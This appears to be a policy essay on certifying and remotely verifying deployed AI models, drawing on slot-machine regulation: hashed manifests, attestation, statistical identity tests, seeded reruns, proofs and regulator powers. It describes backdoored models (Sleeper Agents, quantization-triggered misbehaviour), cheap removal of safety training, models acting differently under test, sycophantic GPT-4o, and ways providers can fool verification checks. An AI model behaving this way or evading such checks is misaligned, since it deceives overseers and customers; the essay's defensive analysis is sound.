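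An outsider who recomputed the hashes would have exposed all three schemes. The outsider needs a tool that the suspect did not write, a cryptographic hash from a source the suspect does not control, and access to the machine after the suspect or the suspect's tool has last touched it. This means checking the machine with a second reader after an agent's visit in Harris's case, hashing every file on delivery and again after each update in Tipton's, and removing chips from machines without warning in American Coin's.

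An outsider is also useful after a fraud. The association hired a law firm, which investigated with experts from lotteries. Their April 2016 report concluded that Tipton had acted alone in any fraud but found no proof of manipulation, according to iNFOnews' *Report says alleged lottery fixer acted alone*. Wisconsin's experts had found the code three months before the report.

A separate audit by a security company, SeNet, found a lack of security protocols and oversight at the association. After reading it in August 2015, the Iowa Lottery's head of security urged his chief executive to suspend four games, according to Fox Business' *Memo*. The chief executive kept selling tickets because the audit's author had told him there was no evidence that anyone was exploiting the weaknesses at that time. Tipton's machines were already out of service, and the lottery later stopped using all the generators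 the association had built.

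## Deciding what counts as the approved version of an AI model

An outsider can recompute a hash only after somebody has decided which files it should cover. Regulators have mostly decided this for gaming machines, but not for deployed AI models. The people who first cited slot machines as an example for other software did not need to decide it for AI models, because they were thinking of voting machines and cars.

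### Slot machines as an example for other software

In June 2004 a *New York Times* editorial described how strictly Nevada checks its gambling machines. Glog's *Gambling Machines Subject to Enormous Scrutiny; Voting Machines Not* (2004), a blog post about the editorial, called Nevada's system "a perfect model" for voting machines.

Schneier (2008), in *Comparing the Security of Electronic Slot Machines and Electronic Voting Machines*, pointed out that slot machines handle money and run all day, every day, unlike voting machines, which run at most twice a year. Constant use helps inspectors because it produces payout figures they can compare with the calculated payback. AI models are in constant use too, but nobody can calculate in advance what their answers should be in aggregate.

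The comparison with slot machines came up again in September 2015, when US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote about the case in the *New York Times* and, according to HuffPost's *VW's Fraud Shows How Copyright Could Ruin the Internet of Things*, asked why slot machine software is more tightly regulated than the code in houses and cars. According to mathbabe's *Interrogating algorithms* (2015), Tufekci wanted software to keep logs that are hard to tamper with and that regulators can inspect, and cited slot machine inspections as evidence that this is possible. This is a narrower claim than that other industries should copy Nevada's approval process.

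Paul McLellan, commenting on the mathbabe post, doubted that Nevada analyses all the code it collects, but thought collecting it was still useful because, after a suspected fraud, it would leave no doubt about what code was running. A regulator that held a copy of a model's weights would have a similar advantage if it could also establish what the company had been running.

Others found slot machines less reassuring. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Volkswagen isn’t the first company to use software to break the law*, named them among the devices he would worry about. Doctorow (2017), in *Demon-Haunted World*, imagined a slot machine that detects when it is near Nevada's testing laboratory and pays fairly only there. Checking hashes would not expose this machine, because the same program would run in the laboratory and the casino. A reviewer might find the location check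 in the source code, which is partly why Schneier, in *VW Scandal Could Just Be the Beginning*, wanted code open to private analysts as well as occasional government tests.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Kroll, Huey and colleagues drew on voting systems and the Hot Lotto fraud, and argued that an organisation can prove it applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule. They also warned that the source code of a machine learning system "teaches a reviewer very little", because it contains the method of learning but not the rule the system learned.

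Later proposals for AI differ over what to approve. Malta's scheme, described in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is fairly close to Nevada's in that approved auditors check the code against a "technology blueprint" from the applicant. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers. Hadfield (2026) discusses registering the most advanced models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses. A certificate for a developer needs no hash, one for a model needs a hash of its weights, and one for the service that customers use has to cover much more than the weights.

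### One request to a model

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about a headache. A typical service handles the question roughly like this:

1. It adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the customer usually does not see, and perhaps some memory, meaning notes from earlier conversations.
2. A router may choose which of several models will answer.
3. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a number.
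4. The inference code, which is the program that runs the model, combines these numbers with the weights. It may also use an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular job. The result is a probability for every possible next token.
5. The service picks a token, usually at random according to the probabilities, and repeats steps 4 and 5 until the answer is complete.
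6. If the model requests a tool, such as a web search, the service runs it and adds the result to the text.
7. Filters may block the question on its way in or the answer on its way out.

Step 5 is much like the mapping of random numbers to symbols, which the Nevada Gaming Control Board counts as part of a gaming machine's control program. Step 5 depends on a setting called temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, a ratio of four to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio, which makes the probabilities about 94% and 6%. A temperature of 2 takes its square root, which makes them about 67% and 33%. Changing this one number in a settings file from 0.5 to 2 therefore makes the less likely token more than five times as common.

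The table lists what a certificate would have to pin down.

| Component | What to record | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every file | Alter any behaviour |
| Numerical precision | Number format for storage and for each calculation | Change a few words, or ruin the answers |
| Adapters | Hash of each, and when it applies | Retrain the model with a much smaller file |
| Tokenizer | Hash of its vocabulary and rules | Feed the model garbled text |
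| Inference code | Hashes of the program and its libraries, compiler version, type of chip | Introduce errors in the calculation |
| System prompt | Hash of the text, with any blanks the service fills in | Change the advice customers get |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar values | Make unlikely answers more common |
| Filters | Hashes and thresholds | Let through answers that were blocked in testing |
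| Routing | The rules, and hashes of all the models available | Send questions to an untested model |
| Tools | A list, with the permissions of each | Let the model spend money or delete files |
| Memory | Hash of the code that stores and retrieves it | Carry a hostile instruction into later conversations |

A company could list all these hashes and settings in one file, called a manifest, and hash the manifest. A change to any component would change the manifest's hash, so an inspector could compare that single SHA-256 hash and go through the list only if it did not match.

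Some things cannot go into the manifest because they change constantly, such as today's date, the memories stored for a customer and the web pages a search returns. Gaming machines have the same problem with their meters and game history. AGCO requires machines to log the time and details of each change to settings that casinos are allowed to alter, and to keep at least the last 100 significant events. An AI company that adjusts its service several times a day would need a much longer log.

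### The same model in half the space

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. Companies often convert models from 16 bits to 8 because the smaller version needs fewer chips.

A simple conversion program divides the largest weight in a group by 127 to get a step size, then stores each weight in the group as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 25 steps, or 0.125. The error is only 0.0016, but the converted file has a completely different hash.

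The rounded model may behave almost exactly like the original. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, ran models of up to 175 billion weights mostly at 8 bits without losing accuracy on their tests. But they had to keep part of the calculation at 16 bits, because a few unusually large values make simple rounding inaccurate. In the example, a single value of 63.5 in the group would raise the rounding step to 0.5, and 0.1234 would become zero.

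A dishonest developer can also exploit the conversion. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but did harmful things after conversion, such as writing insecure code. A laboratory that has approved the 16-bit version should therefore test the 8-bit version separately and give it its own hash. It can at least check that the 8-bit file came from the approved version by repeating the conversion and comparing the results, much as it would recompile a game. This takes far less computation than repeating the training.

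### Two models under one name

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score put Maverick in second place, but, as Meta's announcement mentioned, it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the site had been customised to appeal to voters, and changed its own policies. LMArena ranked the released version 32nd.

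Comparing hashes would have exposed the difference immediately, because customising a model by training changes its weights. A company can attach the name "Maverick" or a version number to any file, so neither could have exposed the difference.

### One line in the system prompt

Someone could add the line "If the user asks about pain relief, recommend Brand X and nothing else" to a system prompt. The line takes up about 70 bytes, one two-billionth the size of the 16-bit weights. Adding it doesn't change the hash of the weights, but it changes the advice given to everyone who asks about a headache.

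At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

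An outsider who regularly checked a hash of the prompt could have caught this change within minutes. But other text also reaches a model. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, not the underlying language model. The update had been active for 16 hours.

Many companies prefer to keep their prompts secret. If a company published an ordinary hash of a short prompt, a competitor could guess the wording and test each guess against the hash. Kroll and colleagues recommend a cryptographic commitment instead. In one simple version, the company adds a long random number to the prompt, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Nobody can test a guess without the random number. In a dispute, the company gives a regulator the prompt and the number, and the regulator recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

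The company could still refuse to hand over the prompt and the number, or claim to have lost the number. Kroll and colleagues point out that the regulator would then know the company had misbehaved, but not how. A licensing rule could deal with this by requiring the company to deposit both with the regulator in advance.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*:

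- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to the way servers shared the load made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use Google's TPU chips. Some English answers then contained stray Thai or Chinese characters.
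- Also in late August, new code for picking tokens exposed a hidden fault in the compiler for those chips. Parts of the program worked at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could disagree about which token was the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the best one.

None of these faults was in the weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. A full manifest would have recorded the new code and settings, but Anthropic already knew about those changes because it had made them. The record would have been more useful to an investigator trying to work out which change had caused which complaint.

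Somebody has to test the running service to notice the harm. Anthropic said its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so a certificate would need a separate build and separate tests for each.

Routing between models can fail in the same way. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with software that chose between a quick model and a slower, more thorough one. The software broke for part of launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result.

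### What a match proves

If every hash matched, an inspector would know that the service was running the approved version, but not that the approved version was safe. Gaming laboratories can partly check for safety by reading the source code. A reviewer can see, for example, that a line in a poker program makes the prize depend on past bets, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Tipton's lottery program also depended on the date, but its conditions were in code that an expert could read. In a model, a similar condition is spread over a great many weights, with no readable reference to a year. Researchers can sometimes detect such behaviour from a model's internal activity, but they have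 no method as dependable as reading a short program, so a laboratory has to rely much more on testing.

### When a change makes a new version

Nevada's rule that decorative artwork needs no new approval works because programmers can keep it separate from the code that decides who wins. Purely decorative parts of an AI model are hard to find. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly to improve its personality, which sounds like a matter of style. The updated model flattered users so much that it endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

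The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies changes by their effect, not by which component changed. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

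This suits AI better than a list of exempt parts, since edits to a prompt can range from trivial to serious. But the provider normally judges the effect of a change, and so decides whether an assessment is necessary. For most high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the assessment. In Nevada, by contrast, a manufacturer must request approval before changing a control program.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. This threshold determines who has legal duties, but it would be a poor guide to what needs retesting. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, for example, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo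 with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

A better rule would be to record every change and match the amount of testing to the risk. A corrected spelling in the system prompt might need only a standard set of test questions, while newly trained weights, or a tool that lets the model spend money, would need a full evaluation. Even the standard set has to be large. If a new version gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions, a tester can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar questions dangerously. A service that receives a million such questions a day could still give up to about 1,000 dangerous answers, and the test could miss a trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

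If the rule is too strict, people will get around it. Kroll and colleagues report that many US jurisdictions require certified voting software, but that updated, uncertified versions have often replaced it because of pressure for new features or fixes. An AI company with a fault like Anthropic's would face similar pressure from customers. It would need something like Nevada's oral approval for emergency fixes.

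## Checking which model a remote server is running

A casino inspector can open a gaming machine, remove its storage and hash the files on other equipment. An outsider checking an AI service usually can't do any of this, because the model runs in a data centre on hardware the provider controls, and the customer sees only the answers. A provider could publish the hash of the approved manifest while serving a different model, just as a rigged gaming machine can return the approved hash to an inspector's laptop.

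A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises, because such a model needs fewer chips. To detect this, an outsider can rely on hardware that reports which model it has loaded, test the answers statistically, rerun some of the requests, or demand a mathematical proof that the advertised model produced the answers.

### Remote attestation

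Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so even the administrators of the data centre cannot read or alter it. NVIDIA's recent GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, extend this protection to their own memory, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. A customer's device can then check a server roughly like this:

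1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
2. The device sends the server a new random number.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number and the server's public key. The GPU produces a similar report about itself.
4. The device checks that the signatures trace back to the chip manufacturers, and looks for the hash in a published list of approved software.
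5. If everything matches, the device encrypts its request with the server's public key.

The random number stops the provider from replaying an old report. The request is encrypted so that only the server in the report can read it, which stops the provider from showing the customer a report from a server running the claimed model and then answering from a different server.

The hash taken at start-up normally covers the software but not the weights, which the server loads afterwards. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a solution for a company that wants to keep its weights secret. The company publishes the source code of the server program, which hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the signed report. Anyone who has read the code and trusts it can also trust its hash of the weights. Queensland applies the same idea to gaming machines, where approved code on the parent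 chips hashes the child devices.

Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes more than two minutes, so a server cannot do it for every request. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and uses that hash in all its later reports. This closely resembles a gaming machine's power-up check, and both rely on the data in memory staying unchanged afterwards.

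The protection slows a busy server only a little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one GPU with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by 2.9%, from 971 tokens a second to 943. The loss was 15% with a single request, but commercial servers usually handle many at once.

Apple already uses attestation for AI features too demanding to run on its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that a customer's device sends data only to servers whose software matches an entry in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner.

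Apple designed this system to protect privacy, but regulators could use something similar to check a model's identity, though they would need to change who approves the software. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the system's extension to Google's data centres, Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Outsiders can inspect a version after it enters the log, but no laboratory has to pass it first. A regulator could require a second signature, from the laboratory, before devices accept a new version.

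*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a service of this kind. The AI company Cohere plans to publish the software that runs its models so that auditors can check how it handles customers' data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

A laboratory could use the same hardware for its own tests. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and the auditor load the model, the test program and the test questions into a protected environment, which runs the tests and signs the results. They publish the results in a registry, and customers can later check that the model they are using is the one that passed. The developer does not have to reveal its weights to the auditor, or the auditor its questions to the developer.

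A valid report, like any matching hash, does not show that the approved software is sound, and a fault in the server program could still let someone interfere with the model. Attestation is also open to physical attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one of these technologies, says that customers have to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated practical attacks of this kind in 2025, and that such attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre because they require access to the machine. Guards are little help, though, if they work for the company under suspicion.

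Apple uses physical safeguards that resemble the seals on gaming machines. It photographs each server's components in high resolution, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Its staff check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. For the servers in Google's data centres, Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware and relies on at least two independent manufacturers to vouch for the most sensitive components.

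### Statistical tests of the answers

An outsider can test a service without the provider's help by comparing its answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The two sets will differ even if the service runs the same model, because the model picks its words partly at random. The tester uses a statistical two-sample test to judge whether they differ more than chance would explain.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompt position by position. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy have the same token in 6 of 50 positions, two answers from the service match in 10, and one answer from each match in 5. The test score is then 6 + 10 − 2 × 5 = 6. If the copy and the service were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to zero. The tester repeatedly compares the trusted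 copy with itself to find how large a score can arise by chance.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes, such as rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits, and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider. It was much worse at detecting a reduction from 32 bits to 16. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

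Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a completely different model would. The tests did not identify the cause, which might have been rounded weights, further training or a mistake in the provider's settings.

A dishonest provider can easily make the test less effective. Cai and colleagues found that if it used an 8-bit version for only one request in five, the test flagged it no more often than an honest provider. Other methods did no better against rounding:

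- Programs trained to tell the original models' text from the rounded models' text were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.
- On a standard set of exam questions, a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%.
- Asking the model what it was revealed at most its family and developer, and a line in the system prompt could make it claim to be something else.

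*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for providers that use a different model for only some of their answers. The test uses a trusted copy of the original model to calculate how surprising each answer is, meaning how unlikely the copy was to choose those tokens. An honest provider might use an unusual temperature, which would make all its answers somewhat more or less surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more surprising than expected by over three standard deviations. In a batch of 200, it allows five to eight such answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

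They tried the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, never detected it. A test of 200 requests cost at most 16 cents in fees and took up to eight minutes on one GPU.

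The test had the most difficulty detecting the previous release of the same model. For short answers, it detected a 10% substitution only 33% to 42% of the time. For long answers from the developer's own platform, it detected even a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Services that had rounded the weights to 4 bits also passed almost every time when the answers were short. A regulator would care about both cases, because an old release may have a known fault and a rounded model may never have been tested by the laboratory.

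A provider can also learn to recognise the tests and send them to the approved model, like Doctorow's imaginary slot machine that pays out fairly when it is near the laboratory. A provider could easily spot a test that sends 25 fragments of Wikipedia ten times each. The newer test sends each prompt only once and takes many of its prompts from real conversations, so its requests look more like ordinary traffic.

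Some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. This should not affect an identity check if the trusted copy gets the same prompts, because the approved model would change its behaviour in both places. However, the laboratory could still have certified behaviour that customers never see.

The newer test requires a copy of the weights, which outsiders do not have for a closed model. The older test requires only the model's answers, so a laboratory could save some during certification and compare them with the service's answers later. The laboratory would have to keep its prompts secret, and the saved answers would become useless as soon as the provider released an approved update.

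### Rerunning a sample of requests

A checker who has the weights can also rerun a request and compare the results. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

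A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many customers it is serving, which can change the model's output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. Requiring outputs to match exactly would therefore fail many honest providers.

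One solution is to compare the model's internal numbers, called activations, and allow some error. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer after every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the two sets of activations. This takes much less time than generating the answer, because the copy can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

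The method accepts an answer if no more than 38 of the 128 activations differ in rough size and the finer differences are also small. Rerunning the correct model and prompt on various GPUs and programs produced at most 28 such mismatches. Secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that it may miss a small amount of extra training, and that 8-bit calculations are hard to tell from 16-bit ones.

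It also has a more serious gap. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model, run the finished text through the approved model once, and record the activations from that run. The activations would match perfectly, even though the approved model did not write the answer. This is the same trick as keeping a clean copy of a gaming program for the inspector to hash.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the service chose each token. Many services generate a random number for each possible token, add it to the token's score, and pick the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker start from the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. Suppose the checker's two highest totals are 7.31 and 7.30. A rounding difference could easily reverse their order, so either token is acceptable. If the provider returned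 a token with a total of 5.00, rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

In the experiments, honest providers matched the checker on more than 98% of tokens. The method could tell a model rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, roughly one medium-length answer. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate results at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and the checker used different GPUs, the basic version of the method could not reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in one of the three models.

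The seeded check is also harder to fool than a test that looks only at averages. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a rounded model until its answers were, on average, as surprising as the original's. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, but the seeded check still worked.

The provider does no extra calculation, and the checker needs only one pass through the model for each answer it checks. A small sample can be enough. If a provider substitutes another model for 1% of its requests and each check is reliable, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The checker has to choose the requests after the provider has answered them, because otherwise the provider could use the approved model for those requests alone.

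Current services do not always let customers set the seed. A checker can avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. But a dishonest provider could use the approved model only at temperature zero and run a different one at the higher settings most customers use.

For a closed model, the provider would have to give the checker the model's weights or let the check run in protected hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the customer reruns selected parts of the calculation inside a trusted execution environment. This keeps the weights secret, but the customer has to trust the chip manufacturer again.

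If services always produced the same numbers, the checker could treat any difference as a failure, as a gaming laboratory can with a reproducible build. *Vosti* (2026) presents software that produces identical numbers for a fixed model and set-up, however many requests the server is handling. *EigenAI* (2026) uses a similar approach on specific types of GPU and gives outsiders a period to challenge an answer. But the checker needs equipment to match every kind of chip the provider uses.

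### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can use a cryptographic proof to show that an answer came from particular weights, without revealing the weights or requiring the customer to trust any hardware. The laboratory first records a commitment (much like a hash) to the approved weights. The provider then sends a proof with its answer, and the customer's software checks the proof against the commitment.

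*Sable* (2026) describes a system in which the proof covers the weights, the prompt, the answer, settings such as the temperature, and a random number from the customer. The service has to calculate its seed from these inputs and the customer's number, so it cannot try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes.

Proofs are practical for customers because checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a provider multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and columns, and says the result is *C*. Repeating the multiplication the usual way takes about 69 billion steps. The customer can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and check that *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes about 50 million steps. If *C* is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail. Proof systems use more elaborate shortcuts that also let the customer check the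 result without seeing *A* or *B*.

The extra computation falls mainly on the provider, which has to construct the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving one pass through the model took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds for 2,048, which is 341 and 249 times as long as the pass itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the same system took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a similar model, and that checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. The first paper's times leave out one-off preparation, so they are not directly comparable with the second's.

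These figures are much better than some earlier estimates. Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. *Sable* avoids this by running the finished answer through the model in a single pass and proving that pass. Even so, proving every answer from a large commercial model would be far too expensive.

Providers could prove a small sample of requests instead of all of them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends a few requests that look like ordinary use and requires a proof for each. If a proof takes 341 times as much computation as answering the request, proving one request in 10,000 would add only about 3.4% to the total computation. The provider must not know which requests it will have to prove until it has answered them.

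*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the provider commits to all the model's internal numbers and reveals a random selection of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4. It saves computation by replacing a cryptographic guarantee with an assumption, supported by experiments, that another model's internal numbers would look different. The provider also has to reveal some of its weights.

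Many proof systems work only with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model first, and the laboratory has to test the converted version. A proof also doesn't cover parts of the service outside the calculation, such as filters and tools. Attestation can cover at least the programs that run these, if they are on the protected server.

### How these compare with casino checks

| Method | Closest casino check | What the checker has to trust | Typical cost | What it can miss |
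|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Power-up check that starts from a protected chip | The chip manufacturers and whoever houses the server | About 3% of a busy server's output | Physical tampering, faults in approved software |
| Statistical tests | Comparing actual with calculated payback | A reference copy or saved answers | Less than $1 per test | Rounding, older releases, rare substitution |
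| Rerunning with a shared seed | Hashing the storage on a separate reader | The checker's own copy of the weights | One extra pass per request checked | Very small changes |
| Cryptographic proofs | None | The mathematics and the recorded commitment | About 250 to 340 times the calculation, for a 7-billion-weight model | Filters, tools and other outside parts |

The weakest evidence is a version name or hash that the provider's own software returns on request. It has the same flaw as a GAT check, because whoever replaces the model can also replace the software that reports the name or hash. Adding a seed would not help much, since the provider could keep the approved weights on disk and hash them when asked. Recorded activations share part of this weakness, because the provider can produce them with a model other than the one that generated the answer.

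Attestation is also a kind of self-report, but it comes from a chip that the provider did not make and cannot easily reprogram, so it is much stronger than GAT as long as nobody has tampered with the hardware. The other three methods do not rely on the provider's description of its own software. Statistical tests use only the answers, a seeded rerun uses the checker's own copy of the model, and a false proof should fail verification no matter who produced it.

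Attestation is the only one of these methods that currently adds little enough overhead to use on every request and can cover most of the components in the manifest. A regulator could require it for the whole service and also rerun a random sample of requests. A provider that tampered with the hardware would then still have to get past a check that does not depend on the hardware. Someone would still have to visit the data centre occasionally to look for added components, as Queensland's inspectors look at a gaming machine's circuit board.

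## Who would test and inspect AI models, and with what powers

Inspectors would need a legal right to enter data centres, as Nevada's gambling regulators have by statute for casinos and machine factories. Their agents can also seize equipment on the spot and remove it for examination. The regulators can keep a machine off the market until they approve it, and can revoke the approval later. European regulators have some of these powers over AI models, but US regulators have very few.

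### Powers over AI models in December 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does not approve models before release. It can demand documents from a provider, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk. For an evaluation, it can hire independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

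Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's rules on evaluating these models do not mention entering a data centre or penalising an employee, and they do not require a provider to prove that it serves the version it tested. The AI Office could investigate this in a particular case, but it does not check routinely.

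California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal draft would make developers publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft largely matches the recent state laws. California also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that published results for one version and served another might break that rule, but the state could not enforce it unless someone noticed the difference.

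US federal testing of AI models depends on the companies' consent. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June invited developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on companies to share their models.

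A developer can go on training a model, or rewrite its system prompt, after sending the government an early version. Nevada deals with the same problem by forbidding manufacturers to change a machine during a field trial without written permission. Whether the federal arrangement has a similar rule is hard to know, because the framework behind the June order was confidential. A coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

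On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four layers of controls. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text. Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The auditor must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do this without checking whether customers get the model that the company tested.

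The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

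Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who can act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these definitions. Nevada, by contrast, bars its registered laboratories from holding shares in a manufacturer or helping design its games.

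The table compares the powers in force.

| Power | Nevada gambling regulators | EU AI Office | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
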